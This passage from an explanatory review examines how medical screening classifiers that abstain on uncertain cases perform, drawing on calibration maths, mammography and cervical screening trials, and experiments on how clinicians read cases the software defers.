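The method in the last row protects nearly all the rare cases, but people still have to read 72% of all cases, so its guarantee may be worth little to a busy programme. The financial results are also hard to interpret. The summary table gives this method an average cost of 0.021 per case, but referring 71.9% of cases at 0.5 each would alone bring the average to 0.36, so the figure apparently leaves out most or all of the price of review. Elsewhere the paper gives an average cost of 0.313 when review is priced at 0.5, compared with 0.510 for a single cost-based threshold. That saving of 39% is more believable.

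Singh and colleagues also allow for human error, and report that the savings last as long as readers err on fewer than 18% of cases. They assume this error rate stays the same however many cases arrive, but warn that fatigue will probably raise it. A programme with few readers may have to limit referrals for that reason alone.

StratCP provides a different guarantee. *Act or Defer*, a 2026 preprint from Harvard's Zitnik Lab, describes it as an addition to existing medical models that needs no retraining. StratCP first selects patients for whom doctors can act on the model's answer immediately, and limits the expected share of wrong answers among them (the false discovery rate) to, for example, 5%. For each remaining patient, it gives a set of possible diagnoses that contains the true one with, say, 95% probability.

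The second step corrects a problem with ordinary conformal prediction. Deferred patients are harder to classify than average, so a cutoff calibrated on all patients may be wrong for them. StratCP applies its selection rule to the calibration set and calibrates the cutoff using only the cases it would have deferred. The 95% coverage guarantee then applies to deferred patients as a group.

In a test with 39 eye conditions, StratCP selected about 119 patients for immediate action with an error rate of 4.8%, while standard conformal prediction selected about 98 with an error rate of 4.0%. For identifying a mutation in brain tumours, StratCP had an error rate of 4.6%, while the standard method's was 9.6%, above the 5% limit.

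These tests concerned diagnosis, and the same 5% error budget could be useless in screening. At a prevalence of 1%, a classifier that labels everyone healthy is wrong only 1% of the time, so screening would need a budget far below the prevalence. In the example with 3,000 abstentions, 2 of 6,842 negative answers (0.03%) were wrong. The set of possible diagnoses is also less useful when the only labels are "diseased" and "healthy", because a set containing both adds no information about the patient.

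### How many diseased people calibration needs

Developers have to check any limit on missed disease using people who have the disease, and screening finds few of them. Suppose they test a fixed lower threshold on 150 diseased people and the classifier clears none of them. If the true miss rate were 2%, the chance of this result would be 0.98^150, or 4.8%. The developers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is no higher than about 2%. At a prevalence of 1%, they would have to screen about 15,000 people to find those 150.

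| Diseased people tested, none missed | Highest plausible miss rate | People screened at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 3,000 |
| 150 | 2.0% | 15,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 30,000 |
| 600 | 0.5% | 60,000 |

A single miss among the 150 raises the limit to about 3.1%. To bring the limit back to 2% with one miss, the developers would need 236 diseased people, which means screening nearly 24,000.

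Conformal prediction seems to need much less. With separate calibration, 49 diseased people are enough for a 2% limit, because the formula puts the cutoff at the worst-fitting of the 49. With 48 or fewer, there is no valid cutoff and the classifier can never give a negative answer. But the 2% is an average over all the calibration sets that developers might have drawn, and a programme has only one. With 49 people, there is a 37% chance that the true miss rate is above 2%, and a 5% chance that it is above about 6%. Singh and colleagues recommend special smoothing methods when a calibration set has fewer than 50 cases from the rare group.

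A larger calibration set doesn't help if its diseased people are unlike those the software will screen. The limit on misses concerns only the diseased, so developers could collect 150 cases from hospital archives instead of screening 15,000 people. But hospital patients often have more advanced disease, which is easier to see. Cases that human readers found at screening are also a biased sample, because they exclude the disease those readers overlooked. If the software and the readers miss the same faint lesions, a calibration set without such lesions makes the software look safer than it is.

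One case with very faint signs of disease can also lower the threshold a lot. In the bell-curve example, if the threshold must be below the lowest score among 150 diseased people, the classifier can clear only about half of the healthy people. If developers remove such a case as an outlier when it is a genuine case of the disease, the guarantee no longer holds.

### A new clinic or camera

All these guarantees assume that future patients resemble the calibration set. A new clinic can break this assumption if the disease is more common among its patients, even if the images look the same. If prevalence rises from 1% to 5%, a score that used to mean a 1% probability of disease now means about 5%, so a cost-based threshold has to change. A limit on the share of diseased people missed still holds, provided that diseased people at the new clinic have the same distribution of scores. StratCP's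 limit on wrong answers depends on prevalence, and the method calls for labelled calibration data from the place where doctors will use it.

A new camera is more dangerous because it can change the scores themselves. Suppose the bell-curve programme limits misses to 2% and false alarms to 5%, and a new camera lowers everyone's score by half a standard deviation. The classifier now clears 6% of diseased people instead of 2%. The abstention rate also drops from 25% to 14%, and a manager might mistake this for an improvement.

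*Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* tested abstention on images from inside the digestive tract. When the researchers split the images at random, the model classified the most confident quarter without error. When image resolution differed between training and testing, accuracy on the most confident quarter was 85%. Specificity was 98.5%, but sensitivity was only 61%, so the model missed 39% of the disease in the quarter it classified, despite abstaining on the rest.

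Results were better in the drug study, which tested a similar change. Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov tested their models on compounds whose chemical skeletons were absent from the training and calibration data. With separate cutoffs, the prediction sets contained the true label for 94.1% of the rare kind, above the 90% target. Conformal theory does not guarantee a change in this direction, though they describe it as expected and safe, because the error rate can rise or fall when new cases differ from the calibration set.

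The direct solution is to recalibrate with local patients, but this takes time. A clinic that screens 3,000 people a year at 1% prevalence needs five years to collect 150 people with the disease, and may well replace its camera before then. Singh and colleagues suggest methods that adjust the cutoffs continuously as results come in. These work best when true outcomes are known quickly, as in credit card fraud. In screening, a missed case may not be discovered until the next appointment or until symptoms appear, so the cutoffs would be adjusted using last year's patients, and possibly images from a camera the clinic has since replaced.

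## What happened to missed cancers when software read only some of the tests?

Breast screening has provided the largest tests of such thresholds. Fewer than one woman in a hundred who comes for a mammogram has cancer, yet many European programmes use double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram independently and disagreements go to a consensus meeting or arbitration. Software that decided even the clearest cases by itself would save a lot of this work.

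The programme would miss any cancers that the software cleared but a radiologist would have found, and would find any that the software flagged but a radiologist would have overlooked. Most studies report the net difference, and the additional cancers found are much easier to count than the additional cancers missed.

### Two thresholds on old mammograms

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, tested a two-threshold design on German mammograms that radiologists had already read. The software clears women whose scores fall below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one and leaves the rest to a radiologist. The researchers trained the software and set the thresholds with data from six screening sites, then tested it on 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations from two other sites. They weighted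 the results to match the mix of cases in ordinary screening.

When the software had to decide every case, its sensitivity was 84.6%, slightly below the average radiologist's 87.2%. Combined sensitivity was 89.8% when the software decided only the cases it was confident about and left the rest to the radiologist. In that arrangement, the software correctly cleared 63.0% of all examinations.

The table shows how the results change with the lower threshold. The four middle rows use the same upper threshold, which flagged 2% of healthy women in the data used to set it.

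| Setting | Examinations correctly cleared by software | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist reads everything | 0% | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| Lower threshold set to clear 5% of cancers | 73.8% | 88.3% | 95.2% |
| Set to clear 3% | 63.0% | 89.8% | 94.3% |
| Set to clear 2% | 53.1% | 90.7% | 93.7% |
| Set to clear 1% | 44.5% | 91.0% | 93.3% |
| Software decides everything | 91.3% | 84.6% | 91.3% |

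Sensitivity rises as the software clears fewer examinations. Lowering the threshold from the 5% to the 1% setting returns 4% of all cancers to the radiologists, if the threshold works as well at the new sites as it did in the data used to set it. Sensitivity rises by only 2.7 percentage points, so radiologists found about two-thirds of these cancers, far below their usual 87.2%, evidently because cancers with very low scores are hard for people to detect too.

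By the same estimate, clearing tests at the 3% setting lowers sensitivity by about 2 points, because the software clears 3% of the cancers and a radiologist would have found about two-thirds of those. Overall sensitivity still rose by 2.6 points, so the flags must have added about 4.6. With the lower threshold alone, the system would have found only about 85% of the cancers, less than the radiologist without software. Leibig and colleagues similarly criticize earlier triage studies, in which large reductions in reading could lower sensitivity unacceptably.

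Flagging more tests raises sensitivity but also causes more false alarms. If the lower threshold stays at the 3% setting and the software flags 5% of healthy women instead of 2%, sensitivity rises to 92.1%. Specificity is also 92.1%, which is lower than the radiologist's.

At the other end of the scale, each additional cancer found takes more readings. German screening finds about 6 cancers per 1,000 women. At that rate, going from the 5% setting to the 3% setting finds one more cancer for about 1,200 extra readings, and going from 2% to 1% finds one more for about 4,800. The second figure is very rough because it depends on a difference of 0.3 points, but a programme short of radiologists would probably stop before the 1% setting.

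These results come from a simulation in which the radiologist accepts every clearance and every flag, including the wrong ones. Real radiologists might correct some of the software's errors and ignore some of its correct warnings. The comparison is also with one radiologist before the consensus meeting, so it doesn't give the sensitivity of a whole programme with two radiologists. Vara, the company that makes the software, paid for the study and employed some of its authors.

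The most important limit is that the data include only cancers that screening had found, 2,793 in all. They leave out any cancer that both readers overlooked, so the two readers together have a sensitivity of 100% by definition.

### The same design in daily use

Vara's software was later used in routine screening. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the PRAIM study, which followed 461,818 women at 12 German sites from July 2021 to February 2023. The software tagged 56.7% of the examinations "normal" and had a warning ready for another 1.5%, so it abstained on about 42%.

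Unlike in the simulation, the software didn't decide any cases. Two radiologists still read every mammogram and chose each time whether to use the software. Those who used it saw the "normal" tag in their worklist. The warning appeared only after a radiologist had called a flagged examination unsuspicious.

In 260,739 women, at least one of the two radiologists used the software. These radiologists saw 2,233 warnings and changed their assessment after 1,077 of them, which led to the detection of 204 cancers. According to Eisemann and colleagues, the programme would otherwise have missed all 204, though the other radiologist reading the same mammogram might have caught some. Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 warnings, and researchers can learn only through follow-up how many of the women in those cases had cancer.

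Radiologists found 45 cancers among examinations tagged normal, or 1.6% of the 2,881 cancers in the whole study. Twenty were in the group with software and 25 in the control group, where neither radiologist had used it. A programme that stopped reading tagged examinations would miss these cancers.

Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if radiologists had not read the examinations that the software tagged as normal. When radiologists read every examination, the detection rate was 17.6% higher in the software group than in the control group, and the recall rate was 2.5% lower. If the tagged examinations had gone unread, the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher, and the recall rate would have been 15.0% lower. The programme would have missed 20 of the cancers found in the software group but still found the 204 detected after a software warning.

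Radiologists found fewer cancers in tagged examinations in the software group (20) than in the control group (25), which is odd because the software group was larger. At the control group's rate, they would have found about 36. Chance alone would produce a gap this big roughly one time in twenty. Radiologists who saw the tag may have looked less closely, although they recalled a slightly larger share of the tagged women than the control group did (1.2% against 1.1%). If the tag did make them less careful, a normal reading would have found more than 20 cancers.

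PRAIM wasn't a randomized trial, and the way some radiologists worked biased the comparison. They used Vara's viewer to read all the examinations tagged normal, then switched to other software for the more suspicious ones, so the control group had a disproportionate number of cancers. The raw detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with the software and 6.0 without. After the researchers adjusted for the tag and for who had read the images, the rates were 6.7 and 5.7. The adjustment held up in several checks, but much of the estimated benefit depends on it.

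Over half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), an early form confined to the milk ducts that may never become dangerous. Radiologists found 1.4 cases of DCIS per 1,000 women with the software and 0.8 without it. The rates for invasive cancer were 5.2 and 4.8, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Software that also decides whom to recall

Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center simulated a bolder design on the 41,469 Dutch mammograms mentioned earlier. When the software is certain, it decides alone, even when the decision is to recall the woman, and two radiologists read the rest. The team chose the thresholds on half of the women and tested them on the other half, according to *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America.

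The software's predictions were certain for 38% of the examinations. The combined system would have found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 and recalled 23.6 women per 1,000, compared with 6.7 and 23.9 for ordinary double reading. The AUC was 0.96 on the certain examinations and 0.87 on the uncertain ones.

The software's certainty was a poor guide to which women had cancer. Cancer affected 9.8 per 1,000 women in the certain group and 8.6 in the uncertain group, with widely overlapping confidence intervals. Radiologists would have read 62% of the mammograms, which contained about 59% of the cancers. In the German simulation, too, cancer was about as common among the referred examinations as in the whole population. These designs give radiologists harder mammograms without a higher rate of cancer.

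On the examinations it classified with high confidence, the software found 85.4% of the cancers, while double reading by radiologists found 88.9%. Since these examinations included only about 41% of all the cancers, the software alone found about 35% of the total. The near-equal detection rate depends on two radiologists reading the other 62% of mammograms as well as they do today.

Two of the published examples show how abstention can prevent a missed cancer. Both women, aged 67 and 63, had invasive cancer, and the software gave each a score too low for recall. But the scores were uncertain, so the mammograms would have gone to radiologists, who had recommended recall for both women. Only one of the cancers found at screening was a confident miss, a case of DCIS in a 52-year-old woman that was visible as small calcium deposits. One of the two radiologists had also called her mammogram normal,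 and she was recalled only after arbitration. Because there was only one such case, the true rate of confident misses could easily be several times higher than the observed rate, or close to zero.

The software was more often uncertain about younger women with dense breasts. Dense breasts contain a lot of glandular tissue, which looks white on a mammogram, as tumours do. The extra abstentions would do these women no obvious harm in this design, because two radiologists would still read their mammograms, as they do now. Some other women would be recalled without a radiologist having seen their mammogram first. RSNA reports that this would happen in 19% of recalls, and Verboom suggests that women may find the system more acceptable if radiologists check those recalls too.

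### Clearing women without a reader

Rule-out triage can save more reading than the Dutch design, but without flags the software cannot make up for the cancers it clears.

*AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* (Bergan, Larsen and colleagues, 2024) applied Transpara, a commercial program that scores each examination from 1 to 10, to 99,489 mammograms from two Norwegian centres. Double reading had found 688 cancers in them. Another 195 were interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a negative screen and before the next one is due. The table shows how many cancers of each kind would have been among the mammograms that radiologists did not read. In the row for scores 1–9, radiologists would have read only the mammograms that scored 10.

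| Scores left unread | Examinations unread | Screen-detected cancers | Interval cancers | Share of all 883 cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 55.4% | 15 (2.2%) | 44 | 6.7% |
| 1–7 | 70.8% | 21 (3.1%) | 64 | 9.6% |
| 1–9 | 89.5% | 71 (10.3%) | 108 | 20.3% |

The percentages in the third and fifth columns answer different questions. Compared with double reading, a programme that left scores 1–5 unread would lose the 15 screen-detected cancers. It would not lose the 44 interval cancers, because radiologists had missed those anyway. But the software would have cleared all 59 women, and anyone who wants to know how often "normal" is wrong has to count all of them. (Some of the interval cancers may have been invisible, or not yet present, at the time of screening.)

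The risk of missing a cancer by leaving a mammogram unread rises steeply near the top of the scale. Radiologists found one cancer in about 3,700 examinations with scores of 1–5, one in about 2,500 with scores of 6 and 7, and one in about 370 with scores of 8 and 9. A programme willing to read examinations only if they yield at least one cancer per 1,000 would leave those with scores up to 7 unread and read the rest.

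If examinations with scores of 1–7 went unread, screening would miss 7 of the 81 screen-detected cancers in the fattiest breasts (9%) and none of the 38 in the densest. This is unexpected, because mammography works best in fatty breasts, where little tissue can hide a tumour. The software gave low scores far more often to women with fatty breasts. That is right for most of them, but readers would see fewer of their examinations and so catch fewer of the cancers among them. The numbers are small, and screening still serves women with very dense breasts worst, since they had ten times as many interval cancers per 1,000 examinations.

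The result also varied by location. In Stavanger, 94.8% of the screen-detected cancers had the top score of 10, compared with 85.6% in Bergen. The centres had partly different X-ray machines, though nobody has shown that this was the reason. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a similar problem in a British evaluation of Google's mammography software. When the developers moved from stored images to live ones at 12 sites, the new images differed enough that the thresholds needed recalibration. A national figure such as 2.2% may therefore be too high or too low for a particular clinic.

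Leaving mammograms unread also reduces recalls, because radiologists can't raise false alarms about mammograms they don't read. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* estimates the effect from 122,969 Norwegian examinations. If radiologists left mammograms that the software scored 1–5 unread and two of them read each of the others, the share of women recalled would fall from 3.2% to 2.6%, and the share with screen-detected cancer only from 0.61% to 0.60%.

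The Spanish AITIC trial then tested rule-out triage on new patients. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports that 31,301 women had their mammograms assessed in parallel by ordinary double reading and by a triage method. In the triage method, the Transpara software cleared the low-risk examinations, and two radiologists read the rest with its help.

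The second strategy cut the radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised detection by 15.2%, from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. It also raised recall by 14.8% and failed the trial's noninferiority test, which set a limit in advance on how much worse recall could be. In *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, Allegretto reports that recall rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, but wrongly says that it passed this test.

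The extra recalls must have come from the examinations that radiologists read with the software's help, because clearing low-risk women cannot add recalls. The whole trial had roughly 220 more recalls and found 30 more cancers, so about one extra recall in seven found a cancer, which is close to the rate under ordinary reading. Some programmes would accept the extra recalls to find more cancers, but they could also clear low-risk mammograms without showing radiologists the software's marks on the others.

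Nearly all of the increase was in ordinary digital mammography, where detection rose by 1.6 per 1,000 and recall by 1.3 percentage points. Detection and recall stayed stable in tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional picture from several X-rays. *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms*, from ScreenPoint Medical, the maker of Transpara, reports 17,333 examinations by ordinary mammography and 13,968 by tomosynthesis. Workload fell by more than 60% with both methods, and this was the main result for tomosynthesis.

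### What a detection rate leaves out

The net gain of about 30 cancers in AITIC does not show how many cancers the strategy missed that double reading would have found. The strategy could have found 30 cancers that double reading missed and lost none, or found 45 and lost 15. Different women would have had their cancers found in each case, and leaving low-risk mammograms unread would be less safe in the second. A paired trial can distinguish these cases because radiologists also read every mammogram under the ordinary strategy. Before-and-after comparisons and comparisons between two groups of women cannot identify which women's cancers were missed because of the new system.

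Even a full paired count includes only the cancers that somebody found. If the software clears a woman with cancer and two radiologists also see nothing, her cancer is not counted in any detection rate. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites figures from the German programme, which found about 70% to 72% of cancers between 2011 and 2016 despite double reading. If the same held in PRAIM, the 2,881 cancers found at screening would be followed by roughly 1,200 others. Eisemann and colleagues could not yet know how many of those women had a "normal" tag when they published, because interval cancers take two to three years to appear. The 45 cancers found among examinations tagged "normal" are therefore a minimum.

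The same correction lowers the radiologist's sensitivity in the German simulation from 87.2% of screen-detected cancers to about 62% of all cancers, if screening as a whole finds 71%. Longer follow-up lowers sensitivity further. In the evaluation of Google's software, which followed British women for 39 months, the first reader's sensitivity was 43.7% and the software's was 54.1%. British women are invited every three years, so that period includes the next screening round, and some of the cancers probably didn't exist at the first one. Because studies count cancers differently, equally good radiologists can have a sensitivity above 80% in one study and below 50% in another.

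A higher detection rate can also include overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused symptoms. Finding these cancers exposes women to treatment that doesn't benefit them. The extra DCIS in PRAIM may include some overdiagnosed cases, along with early disease that would have become invasive cancer.

The best evidence on missed cancers comes from the Swedish MASAI trial, which counted interval cancers in two randomized groups. The software sent lower-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas for them, but it never cleared anyone on its own. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that the software reduced workload by 44.2%, and that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.0 with ordinary double reading.

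Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, followed the women for two years. They found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. The confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be anywhere from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The upper end is just below the 20% increase that the trial had set as its limit. This is good evidence that the software does not greatly increase missed cancers, but much weaker evidence that it reduces them.

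Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The increase is less impressive than it looks. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* gives the underlying counts.

| Group | Women | Found at screening | Interval cancers | All cancers | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With software | 53,043 | 338 | 82 | 420 | 80.5% |
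| Ordinary double reading | 52,872 | 262 | 93 | 355 | 73.8% |

Women were assigned to the groups at random, so about the same number in each should have had cancer. Yet the software group had 65 more recorded cancers. The other group presumably had a similar number of additional cancers that would surface after the two years, or never. Finding such cancers raises sensitivity because it adds equally to the cancers found and to the total. If the software had found 65 of them and prevented no interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78%. This effect doesn't change the interval-cancer rate, which is a good reason to give that rate more weight.

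The interval cancers in the software group were also somewhat less threatening. Seventy-five were invasive, compared with 89 in the control group, and 38 had grown beyond two centimetres or spread further, compared with 48. Gommers and colleagues present these differences as descriptive only. Sánchez points out that none of the MASAI analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis.

MASAI can't show that leaving mammograms unread is safe, because a radiologist read every one. A trial of the same size that left some unread might not show it either. In Norway, leaving mammograms with scores of 1–5 unread would have missed 2.2% of the screen-detected cancers. In MASAI's control group, 2.2% of the 262 screen-detected cancers is about 6. If all 6 had become interval cancers, the number of interval cancers would have risen from 93 to 99, an increase far too small to distinguish from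 chance differences between two groups. Programmes that leave mammograms unread will have to look for the missed cancers directly, for instance by following up the women the software cleared.

### An older case from cervical screening

Cervical screening had a similar experience fifteen years earlier. Laboratory staff used to search whole slides for abnormal cells by eye. *MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011) compared this with a partly automated method, in which software picked out the most suspicious parts of each slide and a person looked at those under a motorized microscope. The samples came from women in Greater Manchester, and in one arm of the trial the laboratory read 48,271 samples both ways.

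One of the two systems in the trial could also mark slides as needing "no further review", a form of rule-out triage. It marked 22% of slides this way, and they contained 3.1% of the cases of CIN2+, which are precancerous changes serious enough to treat. Kitchener and colleagues considered the function very reliable and calculated that it saved money. Reading those slides by hand would have been worthwhile only for a programme willing to pay £2,500 for each additional case found. British cervical screening approved the function after the trial, according to LabMedica's *Automated cervical cancer screening technology identifies all clear samples*, which relays a company's announcement.

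Overall, automated reading found 8% fewer cases of CIN2+ than reading by hand (confidence interval 5% to 15% fewer). Most of the missed cases were on slides that people did look at. The software had brought up the abnormal cells, but the person at the microscope had not recognized them. Staff could read 60% to 80% more slides per day with the software, but Kitchener and colleagues recommended against it because of the lost sensitivity. Staff generally found automated reading more monotonous than searching the whole slide, and preferred to work by hand.

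## Do clinicians read abstained cases as well as they would without AI?

In the cervical trial, people overlooked abnormal cells that the software had shown them. Most studies of abstention can't detect whether software affects readers in this way, because their readers never work alongside it. Researchers collect the software's and the readers' answers separately, then calculate how the two would have performed together if the readers had taken only the abstained cases. The ovarian tumour study with 66 doctors and the German mammogram simulation both worked this way. The simulation also assumed that the radiologist would accept every clearance and flag.

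Such calculations assume that a clinician who knows the software has abstained makes the same decisions as they would without the software. The formula for system sensitivity therefore uses a value of h (the readers' sensitivity on abstained cases) measured without software for a programme that has it.

### A test with hospital clinicians

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states, mostly hospital physicians. The clinicians read written cases of 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure, a severe difficulty in breathing. It is usually caused by heart failure, pneumonia or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), but some patients have two or all three of these conditions and others have none. Each condition has its own treatment, so every patient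 required three separate decisions. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's records to establish the correct diagnoses.

Each clinician made hypothetical treatment decisions for nine of these patients, the first three without AI. For the other six, an AI model gave each condition a score from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score. For the other 134, the software withheld 28 of the model's 135 predictions and displayed a message that the model "defers to you". The model was wrong on about 90% of these 28. Before they could continue, clinicians in this group had to confirm that a withheld score was not evidence for or against the condition and that they should make their own assessment.

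The table covers only the 28 predictions that the software could withhold.

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | AI abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| False negatives (needed treatment not given) | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| False positives (unneeded treatment given) | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Abstention removed the extra false positives but none of the extra false negatives. Clinicians left out needed treatments about as often when the software abstained as when it gave a wrong prediction. The rise in these omissions from 31% to 42% is statistically significant, though the confidence intervals are wide (22% to 42% and 31% to 53%). The drop in accuracy from 62% to 55% could be due to chance.

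The cases with AI always came last, so tiredness might explain some of the missed treatments. But on the other 107 predictions, which everybody saw and which were mostly right, false negatives fell slightly in the later cases, from 15% to 11% in the abstention group. Tiredness may still have played a part, since correct predictions could have hidden some of its effects.

In the same figures, cases the model got wrong were also harder for clinicians. Without AI, they missed 31% of the needed treatments on the 28 difficult predictions and 15% on the rest. A value of h measured on ordinary cases would therefore be too high even if the notice had no effect.

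The preregistered main outcome was diagnostic accuracy, not treatment, and abstention looks better on this measure. Clinicians were right 63% of the time without AI, 53% when they saw wrong predictions and 62% when the software abstained. Compared with no AI, abstention led them to miss disease more often (46% against 39%) but wrongly diagnose it less often (21% against 28%). Neither difference is marked as significant. If both are real, the abstention notice made clinicians more likely to conclude that disease was absent, a shift that accuracy doesn't show and a screening programme would not want.

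### Why clinicians might miss more

Jabbour and colleagues offer two explanations. Clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the model had found nothing, even though they had just confirmed that it didn't mean this. They may also have shown availability bias, the tendency to judge things as more likely when they come to mind easily. A clinician who sees scores for heart failure and COPD but none for pneumonia may think less about pneumonia.

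The second explanation requires several medical conditions to be assessed together, so it would hardly apply to a mammogram that software checks only for cancer. It might apply to retinal software that reports on both retinopathy and macular oedema and abstains on one of them. The first explanation could apply whether the software checks for one condition or several.

Clinicians also rated cases as slightly harder when the software abstained (1.27 on a four-point scale) than when they worked without AI (1.17). They seem to have treated the abstention as information about the patient, but it apparently didn't make them more cautious about leaving a condition untreated.

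Clinicians who have used decision-support software before may be less affected by abstentions. Among the 181 clinicians who had never used such software in their practice, false negatives rose from 30% to 43% when the AI abstained. Among the 78 who had used it, they rose from 35% to 37%. The researchers did not test this difference statistically because the study was too small to compare subgroups reliably. The experienced clinicians were also older, more often men and more often physicians. Being a physician can't fully explain the difference, since false negatives rose by 11 points among physicians overall. If experience does protect readers, the problem might shrink after a programme's first months with the software.

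### What an 11-point fall would do to a screening programme

Unlike in screening, nobody's health depended on the answers in this experiment, and Jabbour and colleagues point out that clinicians may feel more pressure to be accurate with real patients. The clinicians were also choosing treatments for people who were already very ill, whereas a screening reader looks for one rare disease in people who feel well.

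The software also had an unrealistic advantage, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. They did this to study the effect of the notice separately from the quality of the abstention rule. A real classifier abstains on many cases it would have got right. In the worked example with 3,000 abstentions, it would have correctly classified 32 of the 40 diseased people it abstained on. Clinicians might react differently to a notice that usually accompanies a fairly easy case.

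The 11 points are therefore not an estimate for screening, but they can illustrate how much depends on the assumption. In the worked example, the classifier finds 58% of the disease and abstains on another 40%. Readers who find 85% of the disease in the abstained cases bring system sensitivity to 92%. Suppose the notice lowers their sensitivity by 11 points, to 74%:

System sensitivity = 0.58 + 0.40 × 0.74 = 87.6%

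With an 11-point fall in reader sensitivity, the programme finds less disease than the classifier alone, which found 90%. The two would find the same amount if reader sensitivity fell by 5 points, to 80%. With a fall of 2 points, like that of the experienced clinicians, the programme would still find 91.2% of disease. If reader sensitivity fell by 11 points and one in ten abstained cases also went unread, it would find 84.6%.

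### A notice that helped

An earlier experiment had a more encouraging result. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked 198 people recruited online to judge whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. The researchers chose 80 photographs on which a model had abstained, making sure that its underlying prediction was right for exactly half. Each person saw 20 photographs in each of four conditions: no message, a notice that the model had abstained, the model's prediction, and both the notice and the prediction.

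| Accuracy | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| No notice | 58.4% | about 56% |
| Notice of abstention | 61.9% | about 59% |

(The two rounded figures follow from the averages in the paper.)

The notice raised accuracy, perhaps because people expected a difficult photograph and concentrated harder, but the prediction lowered it. When the model was wrong, people were right 41.9% of the time if they saw only its prediction, which is worse than guessing, and 50.6% of the time on average with the other messages. A notice therefore reduced the harm of a wrong prediction even when the prediction was still shown.

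Compared with no message, showing the prediction alone raised accuracy by 5.1 points when the model was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong. People working without a message already agreed with most of the correct predictions, so there were fewer answers for those predictions to correct. The wrong predictions tended to be on photographs that people also found difficult, and participants followed the model more when they were unsure.

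In both experiments, people did worse when they saw wrong predictions, and withholding those predictions prevented at least part of the harm. The results differ on whether the notice itself is harmless. One possible reason is that the wildlife task involved a single question, so no other predictions on the screen could draw attention away. Another is that its main result was overall accuracy on photographs, half of which contained animals. This could rise even if people missed more animals, provided they also raised fewer false alarms.

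Bondi and colleagues doubt that their specific results would hold for other datasets, tasks or levels of expertise. Two wildlife experts who took the same survey also did better with the notice, but their other results followed a somewhat different pattern. The hospital study is closer to a screening programme because it tested clinicians and counted missed cases separately.

### What the reader should see

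A programme could give readers no notice, a neutral notice, the reason for the abstention, or the software's score. Giving no notice comes closest to what the simulations assume, but it is hard to do. If the software clears all the easy cases, readers know that it did not clear any of the cases left on their list. To hide this, the programme would have to mix in cases that the software had already answered, which would reduce the reading time saved.

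The wording of a neutral notice may matter. A tired reader could easily take "defers to you" to mean "nothing found". "The software could not rule out disease" would be harder to misread but might cause more false alarms, and neither experiment tested it. Jabbour and colleagues used a one-question check, which evidently wasn't enough, and they suggest formal training so that clinicians keep considering a condition when the software abstains on it.

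Knowing the reason for an abstention is useful when an image is ungradable, because staff can then take another photograph or dilate the pupil. It is less useful when the score is doubtful, because a radiologist who learns that the score fell between two thresholds still doesn't know where to look or what to look for. Readers in the two experiments weren't given reasons, so the results don't show whether readers would do better with them.

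There is a good case for hiding the score on abstained cases, at least at first, because these scores are the most likely to mislead. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary radiologist who notices suspicious edges on a lesion, sees that the software rates it as low risk, and reports it as probably benign. Psychologists call this anchoring, which means giving too much weight to the first piece of information and adjusting too little afterwards.

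One compromise is to show the software's results only after readers have formed their own opinion. According to Conti and colleagues, radiologists in the Swedish MASAI trial read each mammogram first without the software's marks and then with them. The German software in PRAIM showed its warnings only after a radiologist had called the examination unsuspicious. This order lets readers first judge the image without the software's influence, but they can still drop a correct suspicion after seeing its results.

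Abstention may also change how readers treat the answers the software gives. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) describes a personal finance experiment comparing an AI that advised on every decision with one that abstained on some, chosen at random. People who considered themselves experts accepted more of the advice when the AI sometimes abstained, apparently because they found the advice less tiring to evaluate. Others tended to accept less. The advice was always sound, so accepting more of it was an improvement. Radiologists in PRAIM rejected over half of the software's warnings. Abstention might lead them to accept more, but that would help only if the additional warnings were right.

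### When the radiologist is unsure

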